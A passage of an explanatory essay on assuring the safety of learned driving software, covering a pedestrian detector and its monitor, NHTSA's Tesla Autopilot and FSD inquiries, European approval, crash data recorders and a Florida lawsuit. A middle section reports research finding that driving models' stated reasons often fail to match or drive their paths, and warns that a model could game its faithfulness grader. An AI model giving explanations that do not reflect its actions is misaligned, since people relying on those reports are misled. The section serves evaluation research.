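| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

About 3 percent of the images contained no pedestrian, so the first figure could not have reached 100 percent.

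The detector alone produced twice as many false detections as the requirement allows, so SMIRK needs the monitor. The monitor compresses each image and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is less accurate for unfamiliar images, so the monitor rejects any image whose reconstruction error is too large. This cut the false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 165 to 2,927.

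Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but their figures cast doubt on two of them. The specification requires that 99 percent of five-image sequences have no more than one miss. SMIRK had more than one miss in 2.3 percent of sequences, which counts as a pass only because the results section uses a limit of 3 percent instead of 1. The misses also cluster, since only about 0.4 percent of sequences would have two or more if misses were independent. Clustering matters because a car that receives ten images a second can safely miss a pedestrian in one of them, but not in ten in a row.

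The other doubt is that the misses were concentrated on one pedestrian. Of the 2,762 extra misses that the monitor caused, 2,546 were images of the construction worker. He appears in about a third of the verification images, so the system missed him in roughly 8 percent of the images in which he was within 50 m, which is over the 7 percent limit. Borg and colleagues examined children separately as the most difficult group and found a miss rate of only 0.81 percent. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images will tend to reject unfamiliar people, and an average over all pedestrians can hide this. Targets therefore need to apply to each kind of pedestrian and each condition separately. An outsider can work this out from the published tables, which is a good reason to publish them.

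In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and in none of the 13 with other shapes. Repeating the scenarios with random changes of up to 10 percent gave equally good results. The car hit the pedestrian in two of the original 25, both times when the pedestrian started no more than 20 m ahead. In one, the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the impact, and in the other it hardly slowed at all. The construction worker appeared in four of the 25, but the car never exceeded 47 km/h in those.

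Some of the gaps come from the simulator. Its roads contain only what somebody puts there, so the detector never had to tell a pedestrian from a dog or a poster. Every human figure had the same radar signature. The team switched the monitor off for objects within 10 m because it was so unreliable at close range. With the monitor on, the system also missed about 22 percent of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture.

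### Ordinary code around the network

Engineers can limit the harm from a network's mistakes by surrounding it with code they can check in the usual way. SMIRK does this with its radar calculation. The car cannot brake for a pedestrian in the camera image unless the radar has also found something on a collision course. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes treating a run-time monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. The monitor would detect a failure of the learned part and move the system to a safe state.

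However, this needs a safe state. If SMIRK rejects an image, it leaves the braking to the driver, which is safe only if the image does not show a real pedestrian. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single mistake could prevent it from braking at all. A car with no driver cannot simply switch its detector off. The surrounding code also works best when a simple measurement can expose a mistake. Radar can confirm that an object is 20 m ahead, but not that a person on the kerb is about to step out.

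### One network from camera to path

SMIRK's detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and a tester can compare the box with the pedestrian's actual position. An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a path, usually a series of points that the car should reach over the next few seconds. It does not have to produce boxes, so there may be no detection rate to measure.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward. Imrie and colleagues point out that when such a program has full control of a vehicle, its safety requirements are those of the vehicle, and a reviewer has to judge sequences of actions over the whole drive instead of single outputs. Their simulated delivery vehicle, for example, must reach its destination in at least 60 percent of attempts and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Engineers can test this by counting,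 but they cannot tell from a failure what to fix. Comparing the model's path with a human driver's is not enough, because a half-metre difference that is harmless on an empty road may be fatal beside a cyclist.

Vision-language-action models can also follow spoken or written instructions, and can describe the scene or give a reason before producing a path. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) developed two reusable safety arguments for such models and applied them to one called SimLingo. The first is that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as reversing towards a pedestrian, and the second is that it carries out safe ones. The second is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. They also extended the usual hazard analysis to list the expected outcomes of safe instructions as well as the dangers.

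These patterns help organise evidence, but they don't supply it. Yu and colleagues divide the argument into nine manoeuvres, such as overtaking, and each covers a huge range of situations. The safety case also applies only to the CARLA driving simulator. Yu and colleagues count SimLingo's commentary on the driving scene among the system's functions and write that such explanations help passengers understand what the vehicle is doing, which is true only if the explanations are accurate.

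### Do the stated reasons explain the path?

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models. They first edited a model's stated reason while keeping the camera images the same. For example, they changed "nudge left" because of a truck on the right to "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. They measured how far the path moved, subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

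For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path an average of 3 percent as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless characters moved the path 16 percent as far, so the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Changes of meaning had a larger effect on Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, at 14 to 19 percent, but the most effective edit still moved its path by only 0.64 m on average, compared with 3.28 m for blank cameras.

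A small response to a sentence is not necessarily a safety problem, because a car should not steer into a truck when the sentence wrongly puts the truck on the other side. But if the car ignores the sentence, the sentence is not the reason the car took its path.

The researchers also checked whether the car went in the direction given in the unedited text. It did in 187 of 202 scenes with AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 with Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 with the earlier Alpamayo-R1, which is no better than chance. The test may be too harsh on the Alpamayo models, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further to the right. Even so, the direction given in their text is a poor guide to where the car will go.

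AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, yet changing the text has little effect on the path. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the text determines the path. They may agree because the navigation instruction AutoVLA receives shapes both.

In a third experiment, Manalu and colleagues digitally removed the object that a model's text had named as the reason, such as a stopped vehicle, and ran the model again. The new text no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the new text.

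Sometimes the design explains the mismatch. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that derive the text and the path separately from the same visual information, partly because long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. In such a model, the text could be completely wrong without affecting the path.

Researchers are trying two remedies. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors that compare the text with the path while the car is driving. These could catch cases where the text describes a stop but the car keeps going, but not cases where the car stops for a reason other than the one in the text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training a driving model on about 100,000 scenarios, with rewards for both faithful reasoning and an accurate path. The model may learn to write text that scores well with the program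 judging its faithfulness, whether or not the text is faithful, so that program also needs to be checked by experiments like those of Manalu and colleagues.

### Extend the standards or replace them?

Those who want to extend the existing standards point out that most of a car does not change when one component learns from data. The brakes can still fail, and a collision with a pedestrian is just as severe. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, therefore first identifies where ISO 26262 still applies and where engineers need ISO/PAS 8800. This also lets carmakers keep using their existing methods and staff.

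*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* partly agrees, finding that its statistical methods work largely the same way for learned and conventional software. But it objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for each component. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. SMIRK has a similar problem. Its 93 percent detection target came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and although the team checked that the figure worked in the simulator, nobody derived it from an acceptable number of deaths.

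Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), writing about AI in general rather than cars, argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI needs different safety evidence. Traditional safety cases assume a precise specification and predictable components, they say, whereas developers discover what a large model can do only after training it. They want safety cases to rely more on experiments, statistics and comparison with existing systems, and they want developers to update the cases continually. Some of their concerns apply less to cars, because a carmaker can freeze the version it has tested and there is usually a right answer to whether an image shows a pedestrian. But their argument fits vision-language-action models well, because AutoVLA and the Alpamayo models are built on general-purpose models that nobody specified in detail for driving.

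Another objection is the amount of manual work involved. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) warns that existing methods for learned components require a lot of it and may not scale to systems with many such components. SMIRK needed 34 items of evidence for one detector on an almost empty road.

Extending the standards seems reasonable for a component like SMIRK's detector, because a tester can compare its output with what is actually in the scene. It is less convincing for a network that computes a path directly from camera images, since there may be nothing to check between the requirements for the whole car and the network's millions of weights. Experiments that remove an object or reverse a stated reason can partly make up for this by showing what the path depends on. A technical service could run them without interpreting the weights if the maker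 gave it a working copy of the model.

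## Can the driver act as the overseer?

Learned software is hard to check in advance, so carmakers that sell it in ordinary cars keep a human in charge. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and steps in when it makes a mistake. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, work this way. The driver is the only person who can review the car's decisions as it makes them.

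ESC does not need the driver to supervise it. It acts for a moment while the driver is steering, and it checks its own sensors because no driver could follow 25 comparisons a second. If it finds a fault, it switches itself off and turns on a warning light, and the driver continues without it. Someone supervising partial automation may have had nothing to do for an hour, but the drivers of the Honda Pilots that braked by mistake were already driving when it happened, which may help explain why they avoided crashing.

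### What supervision requires

A supervising driver must pay attention, notice a cue that something is wrong, have enough time to respond and respond correctly. Time is the easiest to calculate. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond travels 75 m before touching the brake. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 64 m. To stop for a stationary lorry, the driver must start responding about 139 m away, or 4.6 seconds before the car would reach it at that speed.

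Even people doing all the driving themselves can find 2.5 seconds too short, as many of the volunteers did in NHTSA's track test of antilock brakes.

The cue is a harder problem, because the driver can see the lorry but not whether the software has detected it. Suppose the car normally starts braking 100 m before an obstacle. A driver who waits until that point, sees that the car isn't braking and then takes 2.5 seconds to respond has 25 m left to brake and hits the lorry at about 84 km/h. A driver who expected trouble and responded in one second would just stop in time. A driver who supervises well will therefore sometimes take over before knowing whether the car would have braked.

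UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rule for driver-assistance systems, warns that the better a system is, the more the driver will trust it and the less closely the driver will supervise it over time. To use invented numbers, suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and the driver misses one in 100 of them. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 100,000 km. If an update makes mistakes ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and now misses one in ten, the rate of uncorrected mistakes stays the same. A maker therefore can't prove that the driver and system together are safer just by showing that the software has improved.

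### 956 crashes

Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-keeping function called Autosteer. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it in August 2021 because of crashes into emergency vehicles. Fortune (2022) reported that by June 2022 the inquiry covered 830,000 cars and the agency had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs. Those crashes injured 15 people and killed one.

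Investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sets out the results. The agency put aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were poor, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged. Those 489 included 75 crashes involving a test version of FSD. The other 467 fell into three groups:

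| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver apparently switched off Autosteer without meaning to | 111 |

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. For 109 of the 211 crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

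| Hazard visible for | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

So in more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond, which is enough to stop in the example above. But in 135 incidents with usable records of the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all.

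These drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's own criteria for being engaged, as measured by the car's monitoring system. The finding is strong evidence that the monitoring was inadequate, but much weaker evidence about how often supervision fails, because NHTSA could not count the times a driver braked and avoided a crash. People driving without Autopilot also hit things they could have seen, and the analysis does not compare how often this happens with and without it.

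In the crashes after an accidental switch-off, the driver had turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, but cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off. These drivers may well have thought that the car was still steering.

Autopilot's design is part of the explanation. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring automatically. The agency thought Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" might lead them to trust the system too much. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with such a capable system.

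### A recall aimed at the driver

On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot, 2,031,220 of them by the agency's count. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), Tesla accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks when drivers used it away from motorways or near traffic lights, as Teslarati reported. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer. The recall treated the way the car and driver work together as the defect, and none of these changes concerned how the car detects a fire engine.

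NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, concluding that there had been a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The same day, it opened a new inquiry into whether the update had solved the problem.

Doubts about the monitoring remain. In September 2026 a US congressman asked the agency whether the monitoring works, after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The films cannot show how common this is, but a monitor that worked well should make falling asleep at the wheel very difficult.

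### Mistakes too sudden to catch

The Autopilot crashes mostly involved drivers who had time to react but didn't. FSD also makes turns and responds to traffic lights, so it can suddenly create a danger. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into this risk, covering about 2.9 million cars. The agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

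Many of the reports concerned red lights. In six, a Tesla entered a junction against the light and crashed, and four of those crashes injured people. At least some of the cars had apparently stopped before moving off. A car that pulls away at 2 m/s² travels about 6 m and reaches 18 km/h in the 2.5 seconds a driver needs to respond, by which time it may already be in the path of crossing traffic. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there.

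Other reports described cars that turned into oncoming lanes or crossed a double yellow line, some with little notice. The agency is therefore asking whether FSD's unexpected moves "forestall the driver's supervision". Even an attentive driver may have no chance to correct a mistake that happens faster than a person can respond.

According to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. Ott also reports that many drivers in accidents said the car had given no warning before behaving erratically. By December 2025, the number of complaints under investigation had risen to 62.

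Tesla's argument has some force when a hazard, such as a parked fire engine, has been visible for ten seconds, since a driver who has agreed to watch the road should see it. The argument is much weaker when the car creates the danger at a red light, because telling the driver to be ready does not give them more time to react.

### Blinded cameras

A warning from the car could give the driver the missing cue if it came early enough. NHTSA opened a third inquiry, into such warnings, in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. Without radar, FSD relies only on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can impair. The car's software is supposed to detect the impairment and alert the driver.

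In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis and widened it to 3,203,754 cars. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had six more to examine. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either failed to detect the poor visibility in the crashes the agency reviewed or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

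An alert that comes one second before impact is almost useless. At 30 m/s, the car is then 30 m from the obstacle, but a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond would travel 75 m before doing so.

Tesla began work on a software update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which suggests that it would have made no difference in the other six. Tesla also described gaps in its data, which the agency believes may have caused the company to report too few crashes.

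NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, asks how long the car takes to recognise that something is obscuring its view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after that it hands over control. These are the right things to measure, because each delay leaves the driver less time to react. The letter also suggests that the drivers may not have known that the cameras were impaired, or that it was up to them to intervene. It demands everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks bears on the limits of using cameras alone.

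The driver is also a limited safeguard because a second check is most valuable when it fails at different times from the first. Low sun can dazzle a driver as well as a camera, and fog hides the road from both. The driver still has the advantage of knowing to slow down when the view is bad.

### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

A high rate of missed warnings might be tolerable if drivers using partial automation still crashed less often overall. Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot, but NHTSA pointed out that these usually count only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. In 2021, airbags deployed in 18 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States. The car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to report a crash, so Tesla does not learn of every severe crash.

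Crash counts are also hard to compare across makers. Most of Tesla's rivals learn of crashes mainly when customers file claims, so Tesla could look worse simply because its cars report more of their crashes. The agency therefore based its finding on whether attentive drivers could have avoided the crashes, rather than on crash counts.

The PARTS study's strong results for emergency braking do not show whether partial automation prevents crashes either, because cars with partial automation generally have emergency braking too. Comparing them with older cars would credit the automated steering with preventing crashes that the emergency brakes had prevented. Comparing the same cars with the automation on and off avoids that problem, but drivers choose when to use it. If they mostly switch it on for motorways in good weather, it will be on where crashes are already less frequent per kilometre.

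A fair estimate would need a count of all crashes, not only the severe ones, and the distance driven in each mode, matched by road type, weather and driver. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each mode, which would supply part of the data.

### How Regulation 171 checks the driver

The UN rule took effect in September 2024 and tries to make supervision something an authority can test before a car goes on sale. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes and to respond in stages if the driver stops paying attention. The table shows the latest times that the original text allows for a driver who looks away at 30 m/s and does not look back:

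| Time since looking away | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 150 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 240 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take over at once | 390 m |
| 18 s | Begin to bring the car to a safe stop | 540 m |

This is far stricter than a monitor that a driver can satisfy while ignoring a fire engine. It should stop a sleeping driver from travelling for miles, provided the camera detects closed eyes. But a driver can look away for almost five seconds before the car has to react, and in that time travel farther than the full stopping distance in the earlier example. Looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds can count as paying attention again, although the maker must have some way of dealing with repeated short glances away.

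If the driver lets go of the wheel, the car must also ask them to hold it. The request must normally come within five seconds, or ten if the driver is watching the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes a later amendment that allows systems to skip these requests and to start manoeuvres themselves. A UN working party has since passed a further set of changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the tougher driver monitoring in these changes but had reservations about the rest, because more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

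UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly detect whether the driver is thinking about the road. The camera measures where the driver's eyes point, which is only indirect evidence of attention.

The maker must also declare the limits within which the system is designed to work, and state which of them the car can detect and how. For the others, the maker must satisfy the authority that the car's inability to detect them doesn't make the system unsafe. If the car detects that it has passed a limit, it must alert the driver immediately and withdraw its help in a controllable way. A maker that declared glare as a limit would have to explain in advance how the car recognises glare, which is much of what the American agency is now asking Tesla after nine crashes. The wording gives makers some leeway, though, because the car need only "aim to" detect its limits.

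Parts of the rule depend on the assumption that supervision works. For example, the driver's continued involvement is "deemed to compensate" for the possibility that a system may not follow every country's traffic rules. The Autopilot crashes are a good reason to ask for evidence that drivers can supervise well enough to do this.

After approval, the maker must notify the authority as soon as practical when it learns of a crash that set off an airbag or injured someone badly enough to need medical attention, if the system was on in the five seconds before the crash. At least once a year, it must also report the number of such crashes, the distance driven, how often the car had to stop because the driver did not respond, and how often the system switched itself off. It does not have to report how often drivers took over to prevent a crash. From those interventions, the authority could learn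 of the software's mistakes long before it learned of them from crashes, and their timing could help it judge how close the cars came to crashing. An authority can ask for more data, but only by agreement with the maker.

### The Dutch approval

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve FSD Supervised. The approval rests partly on Regulation 171 and partly on exemptions under Article 39 of the European Union's approval law, according to Electrek (2026). Article 39 lets a member state approve technology that has no harmonised rules yet, as heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains. The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands.

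RDW stressed that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately, and sensors check their eyes and whether their hands are available. A driver who is persistently inattentive temporarily cannot switch the system on. RDW also warned that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable, so neither the findings about American crashes nor the reassurance drawn from Tesla's much larger American mileage applies directly to Dutch roads.

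Tesla's evidence included 1.6 million km on European roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers and over 4,500 track scenarios. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority also carried out more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing, and checks on how Tesla had collected and analysed its data. That is far more than the single simulated fault the UN annex on electronics requires.

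The assessment compared test cars using FSD in Europe with recent Teslas that did not have it, which is sensible because the cars are otherwise similar. But if the people in the test cars were more careful than ordinary owners, the results would make FSD look safer than it will be in customers' hands. In April the authority called the system "safer than" other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver strictly. In an explanation published after a parliamentary debate in June, the authority claimed only that it is "at least as safe as" them.

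By then nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", a term RDW does not define. If the phrase means no events of a given kind, the formula used earlier for test drives supports a rate below one per 8 million km. This is encouraging for ordinary crashes but shows little about deaths, which are far rarer than that on Dutch roads anyway. The cars had also averaged only about 600 km each, so most drivers were still new to the system, and overreliance tends to develop with experience. RDW has sensibly required Tesla to report monthly instead of annually, which should help it notice if drivers' supervision deteriorates.

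### Speeding, ice and a vote

Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch, but others have objected. In emails obtained by Reuters, a Swedish official was surprised that the system could exceed the speed limit. A Finnish official asked whether Tesla was really proposing hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. A Danish official, by contrast, was impressed by how it handled rush hour in Copenhagen, according to Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*. The Finnish question deserves an answer because 145 of the American Autopilot crashes began with a loss of grip, and one good drive through a city is little evidence of how the system handles ice.

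The dispute over speed concerned a setting that let drivers tell the car to exceed the limit by up to 50 percent. Regulation 171 forbids a default setting of this kind. In September 2026 the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, argued that Tesla's function broke both UN and EU rules and urged governments to reject it (ETSC, 2026). The setting also affects supervision, because the car travels farther before the driver responds. Where the limit is 50 km/h, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond travels 35 m at the limit but 52 m at 75 km/h.

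Tesla made some concessions. In October Germany's transport minister backed fast approval across the EU, and Tesla offered to rename the system (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). It is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The new name may help, given what NHTSA concluded about the word "Autopilot". On 3 November the Dutch authority approved reducing the speed margin to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50% as Dutch Regulator*). That shortens the 52 m to 38 m, but it doesn't resolve the legal objection if the rule bans such a margin altogether.

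France has said it will not authorise Tesla's assisted-driving system as it stands, and Sweden's transport administration wants its ability to speed removed completely, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. EU governments may vote on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population, according to Mannes in *EU may vote on authorising Tesla assisted-driving system at Dec 15 meeting*. If they reject the system, the Dutch approval and every national approval based on it would lapse after six months, according to the Danish road authority.

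## What can be learned after a crash, and by whom?

The next evidence about Tesla's system will come from cars on the road, including some from crashes, whatever EU governments decide. After a crash, an investigator needs to know what the driver did, what the software did and what the software had detected. Almost every new car keeps a short record of the driver's actions. The car may not save the information about the software, and if it does, often only the maker can easily read it.

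### Speed and pedals

An event data recorder, usually part of the airbag's control unit, saves data from the last few seconds before a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006) set common requirements for the recorders that carmakers were already fitting voluntarily. The recorders had to store items such as speed, braking and throttle position twice a second for five seconds. A recorder keeps the data only if the impact reaches a set threshold or sets off an airbag or similar device, so it saves nothing when a car brakes for a shadow and nobody hits it.

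NHTSA later found that five-second records often missed the critical manoeuvres in crashes at junctions and crashes where the car ran off the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore extended the record to 20 seconds and raised the sampling rate from two readings a second to ten. At 30 m/s, the car travels 3 m between speed readings instead of 15 m. A stability-control correction lasting 0.2 seconds could fall entirely between two of the old readings, but the new rate gives at least one reading during it.

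The 2024 rule gave makers until September 2027 to comply. After they objected, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed the change. A quarter of a large maker's cars must now comply in the year starting September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety said the update needed little more than software and some extra memory. Suppliers said the power supply was also a problem. A crash can cut the car's electricity, so the recorder needs capacitors that hold enough charge to copy 20 seconds of data into permanent memory. That is a believable reason to redesign the recorder, but a weaker reason to take until 2031 to make a change Congress asked for in 2015.

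The American rule doesn't require anyone to install a recorder. Over 99 percent of vehicles are estimated to have one, but the carmakers' association said the original deadline might have led some makers to disable theirs.

The European Union's general safety regulation has required an event data recorder in new car types since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024, and the driver cannot switch it off. The data must be anonymous, so the recorder may not store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number. National authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis, including work on type approval. The data can help show whether emergency braking works in general, but they are less useful to a family trying to find out why a particular car did not brake.

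Some recorders also record whether ABS or stability control was active. They do not normally keep the camera images, the list of objects the software had detected or the calculation that made it brake, so the data mostly covers what the driver did. If a driver presses the accelerator while the software fails to recognise a lorry, the recorder saves the use of the accelerator but normally not the software's failure.

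### Who was in control

If a car that can drive itself crashes, investigators first have to establish whether a person was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision, requires a data storage system for automated driving, a separate recorder that logs when the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a severe failure. If the car hits a pedestrian, the log can show that the driving system was on, but not whether the software misclassified the pedestrian as a lamp post.

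A group from the engineers' association IEEE urged NHTSA to adopt its standard for these recorders, which it called a "Scientific Witness" that distinguishes human from machine operation. The agency's 2026 rule changed only the timetable for ordinary recorders.

With driver assistance, a log of who was in control may not be enough, because the driver and the software can each control part of the driving at once. They did in the crash behind the best-documented dispute over a Tesla's data.

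### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control had a limit of 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

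Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They wanted a package of data from the Autopilot computer, which Tesla calls a snapshot and can turn into a video of what the car detected and planned. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the search for this data. The plaintiffs began asking for it in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using the identifiers of the car's computer and of the trip, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computer itself from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot, along with proof that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

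*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that a hacker known online as greentheonly found the crash data within minutes in a copy of the car computer's memory. The car had marked its own copy of the data for deletion once Tesla confirmed receipt, which is standard practice for Teslas. Tesla had proposed switching on the computer to see what it held, but the hacker objected because that could start a software update and overwrite the evidence.

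The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the data, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against the company without a trial. An Autopilot engineer's testimony suggested that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy on its central database. Bloom, who had reviewed the depositions, found negligence but not enough evidence of intent. In April 2025 she ordered Tesla to pay the costs of recovering and testing the data. Even an honest mistake would have kept the data from plaintiffs who could not get the computer or hire someone able to decode it.

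The snapshot and the car's logs give a much fuller timeline than an event data recorder. The distances come from Thadani and Siddiqui, the sanctions order and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Some of the times below are conversions of those distances at a steady 62 mph:

| Time before impact | Event |
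|---|---|
| 66 s | A visual alert warns that cruise control will not brake |
| 11 s | McGee could have seen the junction, 1,000 feet away |
| 3.8 s | Radar detects the SUV at 350 feet, according to the plaintiffs |
| 1.9 s | The software detects a vehicle at 170 feet |
| 1.65 s | Autopilot aborts, with a visual alert |
| 1.3 s | The software detects a pedestrian at 116 feet |

A recorder that met the old American rule would have shown a speeding driver with his foot on the accelerator. One that met the new 20-second rule would have shown the same for longer, but would still have missed the first alert. Neither rule requires a recorder to include the detections.

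The car sounded no alarm about the obstacles and never applied its emergency brakes. Tesla told the jury the video proved that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs said it proved the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

Both readings are partly right. For a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond, an alarm at 170 feet would have come too late, while one at 350 feet would have let him brake from 100 km/h to about 56 km/h before the impact. Full emergency braking at 7 m/s² from 170 feet would have cut the impact speed to under 25 km/h. But the two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking, and one of the plaintiffs' experts acknowledged that he had never concluded the system should have braked.

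The plaintiffs had another strong argument that did not depend on the snapshot. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet drivers could use it on this country road. McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" (Autopilot's penalty for inattention) in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. But the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot.

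In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent (Marquette University Law School, 2025). Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) reports total compensatory damages of $129 million. Tesla's share of these was $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, and it also owed $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had settled separately.

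In asking for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that its handling of files after the crash could not show that the car was defective. Bloom had ruled the data dispute irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla's objection is reasonable, and nobody can tell how much of the verdict concerned the car and how much concerned the missing data.

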